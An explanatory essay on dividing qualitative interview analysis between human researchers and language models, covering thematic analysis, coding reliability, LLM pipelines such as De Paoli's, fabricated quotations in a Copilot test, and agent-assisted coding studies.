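# Human-led and LLM-led qualitative analysis: how to divide the work, and what each approach risks

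## Qualitative analysis and the two ways of using a language model in it

Qualitative analysis is the study of non-numerical material such as interviews, focus groups, field notes, and written answers to open survey questions. Researchers use it to learn what an experience means to the people who had it, or why people act as they do. The work is slow because the analyst must read everything closely, usually more than once, and then justify an interpretation. Many researchers now give part of this work to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad ways. In *human-led analysis*, a researcher forms the interpretation and the model does limited tasks within it. In *LLM-led analysis*, the model proposes the codes or themes first, and a person may or may not review them.

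### From a transcript to a claim

A *code* is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage to mark what it says or means. A *theme* is a broader pattern of meaning that the analyst develops from the coded passages. Suppose a researcher interviews hospital nurses about the tablets on which they now record patients' readings, and one (invented) nurse answers:

> I still write it all on my hand first and put it in when I sit down. The tablet's fine, honestly. But if it loses something it's me they'll ask, not the tablet.

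One possible code is "writes readings by hand before entering them". It restates what the nurse said, so anyone with the transcript can check it. Another is "protecting herself against blame". The nurse never says this; the analyst infers it from her last sentence. In *Thematic Analysis*, the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke (2022) call the first kind of label, which summarises the surface meaning of the data, a semantic code. They call the second kind, which identifies the assumptions underlying the data, a latent code.

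Another nurse might photograph the screen after each entry, and a third might ask a colleague to watch. The analyst compares these passages and develops the theme that nurses answer for a system they do not control. The written claim might be, "Nurses kept second records because they expected to take the blame for lost data, whatever they thought of the tablet." A hospital that accepts this claim would look at how it deals with lost data, while one that had only the restating code would probably book more training.

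A theme in this sense needs an idea that connects its passages. "Problems with the tablets" would cover many passages, but they would share only a topic. Braun and Clarke call this a topic summary in *Everything changes… well some things do*. Their example is a list of barriers that disabled people meet when shopping for clothes, such as no accessible toilets, steps without handrails, and rails too close together for a wheelchair. The list has no shared meaning until an analyst connects the items, for instance through ableism in the built environment. They think presenting a topic summary as a theme is probably the most common problem in work that uses their method.

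*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides qualitative analysis more finely, into four levels based on how far a claim goes beyond the transcript. Descriptive work restates the material, categorical work sorts it, interpretive work draws out what a situation implies, and theoretical work applies an outside concept, such as a sociologist's account of accountability. Each level has its own standard. A restatement has to be faithful to the record, a set of categories has to be coherent and cover the material, an interpretation needs evidence that holds up when someone tries a different reading, and a borrowed theory has to fit the case. After classifying 300 items of qualitative research by hand, Pi and colleagues found that most existing automated systems produced work at the shallower levels.

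In *deductive coding*, the analyst fixes the codes in advance, from a theory or a research question, and then applies them to the data, while in *inductive coding* the analyst develops the codes from the data. Many projects mix the two, and even an inductive analyst starts with some training and hunches. When several people apply the same codes, they write a *codebook*, a list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them.

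*Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) sets out the best-known procedure for qualitative analysis, which has six phases. The paper had more than 120,000 citations by the time Braun and Clarke looked back on it. They have since renamed the phases, and the table uses the newer names.

| Phase | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1. Familiarising yourself with the dataset | Reads and rereads every transcript, listens to recordings, notes first ideas |
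| 2. Coding | Works through the whole dataset, labels passages, collects the passages under each code |
| 3. Generating initial themes | Clusters codes into candidate themes |
| 4. Developing and reviewing themes | Tests candidates against the coded passages and then the whole dataset; merges, splits or drops them |
| 5. Refining, defining and naming themes | Writes out what each theme covers and picks the extracts that will illustrate it |
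| 6. Writing up | Finishes an account that the analyst has been drafting all along |

The order is looser than it looks in the table. Braun and Clarke avoid the word "steps" because analysts go back and forth, recoding data after developing a theme or dropping a theme after returning to a transcript. They also advise analysts to keep accounts that don't fit the interpretation they are developing, which are known as *negative cases*. In the tablet study, a negative case might be a nurse who keeps no second record and has never worried about it.

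One of the renamings is directly relevant to language models. Braun and Clarke used to call phase three "searching for themes", but they dropped the phrase because it let readers think themes were already in the data. On their account, the analyst makes the themes from the data and from everything he or she brings to it. If they are right, it matters a good deal who does phases two and three.

### Agreement between coders, and two ideas of quality

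Suppose a second analyst codes the nurse's answer as "takes pride in being the responsible one". Whether the difference between the two analysts' codes is a problem depends on the tradition they are working in.

In what Braun and Clarke call coding reliability approaches, it has. Two or more people apply the same codebook independently, and the team measures how often they agree, typically with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

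κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, the level this tradition usually treats as reliable. The coders discuss the nurse's passage, settle on one code and perhaps make a definition more precise. The reasoning is that the evidence is in the data and careful people should identify it in the same way.

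In *reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke's own method, the researcher's perspective is a resource for interpretation. Analysts are expected to practise *reflexivity*, which means examining how their own position and choices shape how they read the data. One person can code everything. A second reader is welcome, but to provoke discussion rather than to measure agreement. In *Patients' Experiences of a Nurse-Guided Physical Activity Program for Type 2 Diabetes*, a second researcher independently coded four of the sixteen transcripts for this purpose, and the team deliberately left the two sets of codes unreconciled. "Pride" and "blame" might both survive in such an analysis, or the tension between them might become the theme. Codebook approaches, a third family between these two, keep the structured list of codes but generally do without the agreement score.

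This limits what any comparison between people and models can establish. Studies usually score the model against a *reference standard*, a set of codes or themes that a panel of people has agreed on. That is a fair test within the coding reliability tradition. For a reflexive analyst, a high score means that the model coded as the panel did, but not necessarily that either coded well, and a low score doesn't prove that the model coded badly.

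Reflexive work can still be criticized. Braun and Clarke distinguish weaker coding from stronger coding, which is richer, more precise and goes further beyond obvious meanings. Readers can judge a model's codes by these criteria as well as a person's. Some faults also count in every tradition. The clearest is a *fabricated quotation*, which is wording that a model attributes to a participant but that does not appear in the data.

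### What a language model does with a transcript

An LLM continues the text it is given a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (2025) traces those likelihoods to patterns in a vast body of training text. When a researcher pastes in the nurse's interview and asks for codes, the model returns text that would plausibly follow such a request. That text can go beyond restating the interview. The model may well return "protecting herself against blame", or it may return a much blander code.

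The *prompt* is the text that the researcher gives the model: the instructions and any data they apply to. Writing it can involve more decisions about the analysis than is apparent. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a codebook from 45,000 messages between schoolteachers and an AI platform. Their first prompt told the model to act as an expert educator and asked for four things about each exchange: the subject, the teaching strategies, a score from 1 to 5 for how clearly the request concerned instructional strategy, and the kind of help the teacher wanted. The coding was inductive, but people had already chosen these four headings for the model's labels.

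The *context window* is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Some of the teachers' conversations ran past 500 messages, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping groups of three messages (a request, the AI's reply and the follow-up) and submitted each group separately, with no memory carried over. Newer models accept much longer inputs than the one used for this phase, which dates from early 2024, but a large project can still exceed the window. Nick Buckland, a user research consultant, warns in *Ask, 'Who Is Doing the Thinking'?* (2026) that big uploads can degrade the results without notice to the user.

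### Who goes first, who can say no, who can explain

Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led practices. The article came out during a dispute over whether reflexive researchers should refuse generative AI altogether. Greenhalgh proposes arguing instead about epistemic authority, meaning who has the standing to say what the data mean. Three questions help apply the distinction: who forms the first interpretation, who can change or reject it, and who can explain how the analysis reached its conclusion.

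The tablet study could be done either way. In the human-led version, the researcher reads the interviews and writes down her theme about blame, along with her doubts, before using the model. She then has it find every passage where a nurse mentions answering for an error, and every passage that contradicts the theme. Some of these passages may change her mind. If the hospital asks why the theme is blame and not distrust of technology, she can use her notes to show where she considered distrust and why she rejected it.

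In the LLM-led version she uploads twenty transcripts and asks for themes. The model returns five, one of them "accountability anxiety". She checks the quotations, renames one theme, deletes another and approves the rest. Now the hospital asks its question. She can point to the supporting passages and say that she found them convincing, but she can't say why this reading came up and distrust did not. She could ask the model, which would produce a fluent answer, but that answer would be new text and no record of how the theme came about. (People misremember their reasons too, which is one use of memos, the notes that analysts keep as they go.)

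The second question has the same answer in both versions, because she could have rejected all five of the model's themes, just as she could have rejected her own. A researcher can have the final say on every theme even when another person or a model did the analysis first and she reviewed it. Buckland describes this reversal of roles, with the model as analyst and the human as reviewer.

Researchers can have real authority over the labels in an analysis that is still LLM-led, as the project of Liu and colleagues shows. The model proposed labels, and the researchers decided what to keep, merge or discard. They read raw messages alongside the output, and they contrast their procedure with handing the analysis to a model and auditing a sample. The work is still LLM-led by the definition used here because the model's labels came first, and Liu and colleagues grant that anyone consolidating such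 labels is "interpreting an interpretation". Three trained coders later applied the finished codebook to 2,560 fresh messages and added five codes that the model-assisted phases had not surfaced. Several of these matched uses or groups of users that had grown over the year, so not all were oversights. Still, being able to reject proposed labels does little to help researchers notice that a label is missing.

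DeTAILS (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) is a tool that drafts codes and themes and lets the researcher edit them at every stage. Eighteen qualitative researchers tried it on Reddit posts. They kept formal control throughout, but their reflection often went into verifying the output rather than questioning their own analytic assumptions.

*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) is a clear example of human-led analysis. The researchers had a model extract information from group discussions, with verbatim quotations so they could check it, but did not ask it for themes. They first compared the model's extractions with independent human ones for two of the five groups, and found that the extractions largely overlapped.

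Other cases are harder to classify. When a person writes a codebook and a model applies it, the work counts as human-led because the person sets the frame, but the model still has to do some interpretation to decide whether the nurse's remark belongs under "protecting herself against blame". Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, face the same difficulty with their proposed model, which would point out to a research team where its members disagree. They say it would structure what the team looks at without interpreting the data, but then ask whether choosing the disagreements isn't already interpretation, which it probably is, a little. The labels work best when applied to a particular step, since a project can have human-led themes and LLM-led codes.

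The labels "human-led" and "LLM-led" do not indicate how capable models are or how good an analysis is, since an LLM-led analysis might be excellent and a human-led one poor. *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) separates claims about what current models can do, which may not hold for the next model, from commitments about who ought to hold interpretive authority, which no model's performance could settle.

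### Why "human in the loop" covers both

Researchers often say they use a model with a *human in the loop*. The phrase covers any arrangement in which a person checks or approves the model's output, regardless of who forms the interpretation, so it applies to both versions of the tablet study.

The ambiguity is older than the use of LLMs on interviews. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, point out that people use "human-in-the-loop" for two different kinds of system. In one, an AI recommends videos and a person occasionally corrects it. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI flags the patient's diabetes as a reason not to. They would call the second "AI-in-the-loop" because the human decides. However, classifying systems by who decides doesn't show whether the person or the AI made the first judgement.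 They also count it as collaboration when a physician selects a treatment plan from candidates that an AI generated. Both physicians decide, but only the one who prescribed steroids formed a judgement before seeing the AI's output.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends that in human-in-the-loop systems generally, the AI supply solutions and analysis while people make the final decision. Applied to interviews, this arrangement would be LLM-led analysis. Buckland rejects the phrase "human-in-the-loop" because it makes the researcher a checkpoint in a process the AI runs. He is right about that use of the phrase, but it also describes a researcher who writes her own themes and then checks a model's list of quotations.

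A reader who sees "human in the loop" in a methods section knows that somebody looked at the output, but not whether that person had already formed their own interpretation of the interviews. The order may matter. In experiments on usability evaluation that Wang and Kuang draw on, AI suggestions triggered confirmation bias when they came before the evaluators' own analysis, but helped the evaluators check their work when they came afterwards.

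## How an LLM-led analysis runs

An LLM-led analysis is usually a chain of prompts in which the model works on its own earlier output. De Paoli ran such a chain on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025). He printed his prompts, so a reader can follow the analysis from transcript to theme. He had tried a first version on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Can Large Language Models emulate an inductive Thematic Analysis of semi-structured interviews?* (2023).

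De Paoli's material came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense and quickly changing emotions. Dunn and colleagues collected accounts from 12 of these parents and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. They deposited the transcripts in an archive and published their analysis in 2020, which gave De Paoli human themes for comparison.

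### From transcripts to codes to themes

The model first codes one interview at a time. De Paoli prompts it for codes that capture "explicit and latent meanings" across the whole text. Each code gets a name of at most five words, a fifty-word description and an illustrative quotation. He wants stable output, so he sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero.

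Coding interviews separately produces duplicate codes. To take an invented example, one parent's interview might yield "fear of being judged" and another's "worry about judgement". To merge duplicates, the pipeline compares the interviews in pairs. The model receives a code from one interview along with codes from the other, and labels each of the latter true or false depending on whether it conveys the same or a similar meaning. The pipeline combines matching codes into one and keeps the quotations from both. It then compares and merges the resulting lists in the same way, two at a time, until a single list is left.

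Finally, the model sorts that list into themes. It gets the name and description of each code, plus the research question of the original study, and returns a name, a short description and a list of codes for each theme. De Paoli ran these steps on the data from parents, the data from practitioners, and both together. In the joint run, he had the model draft sub-themes first and then group them into themes.

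| Material | Codes before merging | Codes after merging | Unique ÷ total | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 146 | 52 | 0.36 | 8 |
| Practitioners | 115 | 49 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Both together | 273 | 84 | 0.31 | 10 |

After the coding step, the model never goes back to the transcripts. None of De Paoli's prompts covers Braun and Clarke's fourth phase, in which the analyst tests themes against the data, so the later steps can't recover anything the coding missed. The themes also read a lot like topics. The description of "Support Systems and Community", for example, stresses the importance of community and support systems. In Pi and colleagues' scheme, this is categorical work, one level below interpretation.

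A person still makes many decisions in an LLM-led analysis. De Paoli chose the prompts and settings, supplied the research question, and separated parents from practitioners. He also asked for 14 sub-themes because that was close to the number in the original study. But a researcher could make all of these choices without reading an interview.

The model followed the instructions only loosely. It returned 16 sub-themes, and it put "Barriers to Effective Parenting" under two themes although the prompt ruled out duplicates. The theme prompt required every code to be assigned, but the model left out four of the practitioners' codes. De Paoli reasonably regards leftover codes as normal because human analysts have them too, though a human analyst normally knows which codes she left out and why. These errors are easy to catch by counting, but counting can't show whether the model followed the instruction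 to capture latent meanings.

### What the counts can show about saturation

*Saturation* is the point at which new data add no new codes. Researchers often use it to justify stopping recruitment. De Paoli uses a simple measure of it, the ratio of unique codes to total codes. The parents' interviews produced 146 codes, of which only 52 were unique, so the model found much of the same content in more than one interview.

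The ratio measures repetition but can't show when it began, and saturation depends on that. Two projects could each have ten interviews, 100 codes and 30 unique codes. In one, all 30 have appeared by the fourth interview, while in the other, about two new codes keep appearing per interview until the end. Both ratios are 0.30, but only the first project has a case for stopping.

The problem appears in De Paoli's own numbers, where the joint run has the lowest ratio and so counts as the most saturated. Yet the list of unique codes grew from 52 for the parents alone to 84 with the practitioners included. Even allowing for some variation between runs, the practitioners seem to have added around thirty new codes.

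The ratio also depends on how readily the model merges codes. A prompt that tells the model to merge codes with "similar" meanings will produce a shorter list than one that requires identical meanings, and the results would look very saturated if the model labelled everything "emotional challenges". The separate runs produced 261 initial codes in total, while the joint run produced 273. Since the model codes each interview independently, the same interviews should have given the same total. De Paoli does not explain the difference, which could come from variation in the model's output even at temperature zero, or from some difference in the files.

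### The Copilot test and De Paoli's rerun

De Paoli chose this dataset to respond to a test that Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues reported in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). In September 2024 they gave five published health datasets to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. The UK Data Service, which held most of the data, allowed them to use only a closed system. They uploaded each dataset whole, with one prompt covering every step from familiarisation to the final report. Copilot had to provide four to eight themes, quotations for each, the number of participants behind each and a transparent account of the process, all within 800 words. Copilot took between one and just over two minutes. The researchers ran the prompt three times per dataset and appraised the first output.

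On the Dunn data, Copilot returned eight themes about parents and none about practitioners, who made up 21 of the 33 participants. According to De Paoli's summary of the results, seven of its eight quotations were fabricated and the eighth was altered. Jowsey and colleagues later replaced their supplementary tables of quotations and themes in a *Correction* (2025). Across the five datasets, an average of 58% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated, but the rate varied widely, and all 14 quotations in one output were accurate. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages of datasets that sometimes ran past 150 pages. That would explain the missing practitioners if the parents' transcripts came first in the upload.

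De Paoli blames the design of the test, arguing that Jowsey and colleagues overloaded the model with a whole dataset, asked for every phase at once and never revised the prompt in light of the output. The prompt also left out the research question and asked for eight themes in 800 words, which leaves about a hundred words each, including quotations. Jowsey and colleagues had piloted their prompt, and they acknowledge that other kinds of prompting might have produced more accurate output. They concluded only that they could not recommend the current version of Copilot for thematic analysis, which is a narrower claim than De Paoli's criticism suggests.

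The rerun removes some of the failures. The practitioners now have six themes, partly because De Paoli analysed their data in a separate run. He also checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all of them to the data. In four, the model had cut words from the middle without marking the cut. One practitioner talks about childcare, moves on to school holidays, breaks off and starts again, but the model's version reads continuously as "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli counts these four as accurate. Under Jowsey and colleagues' categories they would be modified, which makes the tally 17 verbatim, four modified and none fabricated. If the sample was random, finding no fabrications in 21 quotations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, though that would be far lower than seven in eight.

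The comparison of themes is much weaker evidence. De Paoli matched the model's themes to the original ones himself, using their labels and some of the descriptions. He acknowledges this and argues that Jowsey and colleagues also worked from labels. Nine of the eleven original themes in his table have a match for at least one group, but some of the matches are generous. For example, he pairs the practitioners' theme "Managing emotions" with "Need for Tailored Interventions". "Impact of trauma" and "Connection through shared understanding" have no match in the separate runs, although Dunn and colleagues found each theme among both parents and practitioners. Trauma does appear as a sub-theme in the joint run, so whether it appeared in the results depended on how De Paoli divided the files. Three of the model's themes for parents, including "Honesty and Openness in Parenting", match nothing in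 the original. They could be padding, or things the original team passed over. Someone would have to check the interviews to find out.

De Paoli is right that the Copilot result didn't reveal a limit on language models in general. But he changed the model, the input size, the number of steps and the wording at once, so we can't tell from the rerun which change helped. The rerun also doesn't establish that the new themes are good, and De Paoli himself doubts that the system did better than Dunn and colleagues. Both tests used models that are now old, so neither measures the fabrication rate of the models researchers use today.

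### Teams of agents, coding agents and very large studies

Several newer systems divide the analysis among *agents*, copies of a model that have different instructions and pass their output to one another. Thematic-LM, which Qiao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has coders, reviewers and aggregators. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) describes this division of roles as an attempt to make the themes less homogeneous. Its main result was that changing the agents' personas and temperature affected how they reached consensus but did little for accuracy.

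*Auto-TA* (2025) goes further by running the analysis "without human review". Four GPT-4o agents with different assigned identities each code the full transcript, and other agents cluster their codes into themes. A feedback agent then proposes adding, splitting, combining or deleting themes. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, adjusts the agents that write the themes. People set the identities and the feedback and reward criteria before the analysis starts. *Auto-TA* describes this as completing the first three steps of reflexive thematic analysis. That is an odd claim, because reflexive analysis requires researchers to examine their own influence on the findings, and no researcher takes part once the analysis starts.

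*SFT-TA* (2025) gives some of its agents extra training on examples. Used alone, these agents scored slightly below the baseline on a text-matching comparison with human themes, but in a team with an evaluator and a refiner they scored 10.3% above it. The score measures resemblance to one human analysis. Auto-TA's four coders are not equivalent to four analysts, because they are all GPT-4o in different roles and a blind spot in the model is likely to affect them all.

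A *coding agent* is a model that can write programs, run commands and edit files ("coding" here refers to software). *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) studies how developers discuss AI-assisted programming. One researcher first coded five documents by hand and produced 40 codes, which the three researchers grouped into eight. The first author then revised the codebook ten times with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent went through the whole corpus twice, once to filter it and once to code it, while the first author reviewed the output at each step and decided every structural change. This is a mixed case, because people created the first codes and the model assigned almost all the later ones. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) gives an agent a small database in which it can create, change and delete codes. The database logs every change, so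 researchers can trace the work afterwards.

The largest example is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). Over one week, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude-powered classifiers then sorted the interviews by what people wanted from AI, what they feared and how they felt about it, and Claude picked representative quotations. A small team designed and ran the analysis, and manually reviewed the quotations selected for publication to remove identifying details. Anthropic (2025) had tested the interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals. In that test, human researchers edited the interview plan beforehand and worked with the tool on the analysis.

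Reading all 80,508 interviews at five minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work, so nobody could check every interpretation behind the headline percentages. The researchers decided that each person would get a single main wish. One office worker in Colombia valued efficiency because it had left an evening free for cooking with their mother. The classifier has to count that answer as either "professional excellence" (18.8% of respondents) or "time freedom" (11.1%), and both figures depend on how it makes such choices. In a follow-up, Anthropic used a classifier to infer how much productivity people in different occupations had gained, and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. Such intervals usually reflect variation between respondents and don't account for the classifier misreading them.

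### How quotations come to be fabricated

A language model generates a quotation in the same way as the rest of its text. When the source passage is in its context, the most likely continuation is often the passage itself, so the quotation is accurate. When the model has already written a theme and been prompted to support it, a sentence that only sounds like support may be more likely than a real quotation. For example, Copilot attributed this quotation to a dataset on health policy after Brexit: "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland". Few people talk like that in an interview, and the sentence reads more like a line from a report. Jowsey and colleagues could not find statements in the data from which Copilot might have assembled it.

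This may be one reason De Paoli's chain did better. His prompt collects each code and its quotation from a single interview, before any themes exist. Copilot had to handle the whole dataset and write the themes and quotations in a single step.

Fabricated quotations are among the easier failures to catch, because a simple program can search the transcripts for every quotation. An exact search would also flag the four quotations that the model had shortened. It won't show whether a genuine quotation is typical, or whether the speaker took it back a minute later.

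### A different model or prompt gives a different codebook

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) measured how much the choice of model matters. Eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same prompt and the same 15 interviews on each of six workplace topics. Each model wrote a codebook for each topic and then applied it to the full set of 668 interviews. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per codebook and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, for protected time and recovery, and for stress. GPT-4.1 had three broader codes, one of which combined workload intensity with sustainability. A company that wanted to know whether its staff had enough time to recover would get a direct answer only from Claude Opus 4.8's codebook.

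Tamme and colleagues also had every model apply the codebooks that Opus had written. They scored agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Repeated runs of one model agreed at 0.78 to 0.91, but different models agreed at only about 0.69. So a researcher who reruns her own model and gets the same codes has learned little about whether another model would produce them. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding to compare with, so they can't say which codebook was best. Each model also wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the difference between codebooks could be chance.

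Prompts also affect the analysis. In *LATA*, Wang, Erqsous and colleagues (2025) analysed 14 interviews by hand, then developed prompts over several rounds to guide GPT-4 through a similar process. De Paoli recommends this kind of revision, and it is sensible. But researchers who already have their own themes when they revise the prompts may unintentionally steer the model towards them. The resulting agreement between the model's themes and their own would overstate what the model can do on interviews that nobody has analysed.

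### Long inputs, and what splitting them costs

Copilot's reliance on the opening pages is an extreme case of the difficulty LLMs have with a lot of text at once, and researchers still work around it with newer models. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on transcripts from 31 participants and split the coding into four batches because long inputs can degrade the output. Tamme and colleagues sent most models 60 passages at a time but gave Gemini 30 and DeepSeek 20 because their answers tended to get cut off. The analysis treated any passage a model skipped as uncoded, so an empty result could mean either that no code applied or that the model had failed to answer.

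When the data is split, the model never processes all the interviews at once. Suppose one nurse says the tablets made her feel watched and another, in a different batch, says they made her feel trusted. If the model labels both passages "feelings about the tablet", the contrast is lost before the theme step begins. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) coded each interview segment with no memory of earlier ones. On five segments, the model produced fewer distinct codes and fewer, larger themes than the human annotators did. Five segments is a very small sample, but one would expect broad labels to lose contrasts of this kind.

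### Reasons the model gives for its choices

Some pipelines prompt the model to explain why it grouped codes together. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), the model merges similar codes and fills in a table with a reason for each grouping, and researchers then review all the groupings. De Paoli's pipeline can also prompt the model for a short explanation of each merge, which he thinks could be part of the system's reflexivity.

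It helps to separate the log, which records what happened (codes 12 and 31 were merged), from the model's explanation of it. The explanation is new text, and may be no more than a plausible reason for merging two codes with those names. A reviewer can still compare the reason with the passages and reject the merge if the reason is bad. But a good reason is weak evidence that the merge was right, and fluent wording may make a reviewer more inclined to accept it. One quick check is to ask the model, in a fresh conversation, why the two codes should stay separate. If that answer is just as convincing, the reviewer will have to read the passages and decide for herself.

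## How a human-led analysis uses a model

In the pipelines above, the model codes first and people review its output. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt instead had a person code first in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. They surveyed software developers in August and September 2026 about how they would like to work with a coding agent, and 154 people answered in their own words. Prechelt coded some of the answers himself before he brought in an agent running Claude Opus 5.

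### Eight rounds of suggestions and decisions

Prechelt coded about a third of the answers by hand and defined six main families of codes. Three covered the conditions, means and goals of working together with an agent, and the other three covered the same aspects of handing a task over. He also wrote memos for the agent on the state of the work, the coding conventions and what to look for.

Prechelt started each round by giving the agent a task. The agent then wrote a review document of 300 to 700 lines, with suggestions about the definitions of codes and the passages they applied to. Prechelt wrote his reactions into the document, accepting some suggestions, changing or rejecting others and adding some of his own. This typically took him one to three hours. The agent then carried out his decisions in a database of codes.

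The first three rounds tidied up codes that Prechelt had already drafted. In the fourth, the agent applied the codes to the answers he had not coded. The fifth and sixth developed two further ideas: that some respondents state a plain preference without an engineering reason, and that some think of collaboration as a whole development process. In the seventh, the agent coded 18 new answers, and the codebook needed no changes. Ververs and colleagues count this as evidence of saturation. It is better evidence than De Paoli's ratio because it shows that the codes had stopped changing by a certain point, but an agent told to apply existing codes may be slow to propose new ones. In the eighth round, the researchers tightened the use of the codes for personal preferences, having noticed while writing the article that these codes appeared too often.

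Reviewing eight documents at one to three hours each took between 8 and 24 hours, on top of the manual coding and the setup. The process was exhausting, but the researchers estimate that it was several times as fast as manual coding would have been. Nobody tested this estimate by coding the same answers entirely by hand. The dataset was also small. If the answers averaged 500 characters, they would total about 13,000 words, roughly one or two long interviews. By comparison, *LLM-TA* (2025) puts the human time for an inductive analysis of nine lengthy transcripts at about 30 hours. Prechelt's analysis may have been much finer, since he ended up with 38 codes in the six main families, many with paragraph-long definitions, but the comparison still gives reason to question the estimated speedup.

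### What the log and memos make traceable

The researchers published their prompts and review documents for all eight rounds. Anyone with these files and the database's log of changes can trace a doubtful code to the suggestion that led to it, see how Prechelt reacted, and look up the resulting change.

The memos carried goals and conventions from one round to the next. By the end there were seven, including one on conditions that respondents disagreed about. Such notes can help establish where an idea came from. For example, the hypothesis about whole development processes appeared in the agent's document for the sixth round, but it had been pending since the first.

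The log covers only changes. It does not show which answers the agent retrieved before making a suggestion, or which passages it passed over.

### Where the agent could still steer the researcher

Ververs and colleagues describe a division in which the human supplies the major ideas and the agent adds minor ones. The six families fit that description, though they also owe a lot to the survey, which had defined a divided and a collaborative style of working and asked respondents when and why they would want each. The agent had more freedom within the families. Prechelt first prompted it to flag codings that seemed wrong and to make the definitions more concrete. The agent also suggested codes that were missing from the families, and the researchers found most of these suggestions good.

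Definitions matter because they determine which passages count. One code covers developers who write the software themselves and use the agent for advice and drafts. Its definition excludes developers who merely approve the agent's work: "where the human only gates what the agent produced, authorship is the agent's". If the same rule applied to the analysis itself, Prechelt would be the author of the six families, but he would be closer to a gatekeeper wherever he accepted a definition as the agent had written it.

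The agent probably had the most influence in the sixth round. Prechelt proposed a procedure for finding the features that make an answer "holistic", meaning that it describes an entire process. He then asked the agent what it would change and which approach it expected to work best, and told it to go ahead with whatever procedure resulted. The codes from this round support one of the article's three main findings about collaboration. The hypothesis existed before the round, but the agent could shape both the test and the features Prechelt looked for.

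A review document can also influence the analysis through what it leaves out, since Prechelt had to notice any omissions himself in documents of up to 700 lines. Someone could use the published documents to count how many suggestions he accepted in each round and check whether he rejected fewer towards the end of a long round. Those numbers would be a better guide to who led the analysis than the researchers' own description.

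The researchers relied fully on the agent to apply the codes. They noticed that it sometimes marked too long or too short a passage, and sometimes used a code where it did not belong. They argue that this is harmless in exploratory work, where a few doubtful examples don't matter as long as enough convincing ones remain. That argument covers wrongly applied codes but not missed ones. If the agent overlooked the only two answers that expressed an unusual view, no convincing examples of it would remain. Parts of the article also depend on counts. For example, it ranks keeping the final say (16 instances) ahead of approving the agent's suggestions (13) as a way of collaborating, and a handful of errors could reverse that order.

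### Tasks to hand over once the themes exist

A researcher can work in this way without an agent or a database. Buckland, a consultant, recommends a protocol for ordinary interview studies, but offers no trial of it. The researcher runs the sessions, writes down her impressions straight away, compares notes with observers and rereads the transcripts. She then writes out her themes, with definitions, supporting quotations and doubts, before she gives the model limited tasks and checks its output. Buckland calls writing the themes down first the critical step. Reading first is not enough. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, the researchers read and organised their excerpts before they used a model, but the model then wrote the codes.

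| Task | What the researcher supplies | How she checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passages for a theme | The theme's definition, including what it leaves out; full transcripts | Searches for each quotation and reads around it; reads a few transcripts in full to see what the model missed |
| Searching for negative cases | A claim that a passage could contradict; all transcripts, including those where the theme is absent | Reads each candidate in context, then keeps, narrows or drops the claim |
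| Comparing groups | Group labels; the same definitions and instructions for every group | Counts people as well as passages; reads some uncoded passages from each group |
| Checking consistency | The codebook; coded passages in the order she coded them | Rereads the passages that the model flags and decides whether she slipped or the code's meaning changed |

Models can miss many relevant passages when asked to find them. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the passages that people and two versions of a model selected from the same data. One version found 56% of the human selections. The other, which drew on a knowledge base, found 29%, all of them among those the first had found. More than a quarter of the second version's "excerpts" were interpretive summaries rather than quotations. The study compared whole analyses, so a model asked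 to find passages on one named theme might do better.

The model's misses may follow a pattern. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026), four researchers coded a five-page interview by hand and then with a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. One participant put the accuracy of the model's excerpts at 50–60% and said that when an interviewee made a claim and illustrated it only later, the model often captured the claim and ignored the example. That is one person's impression of a small model, and larger ones may well do better. But passages that express an idea indirectly, as when a nurse says "it's me they'll ask" without mentioning blame, deserve a separate check, because a text search can confirm that a quotation is real but can't reveal one that the model missed.

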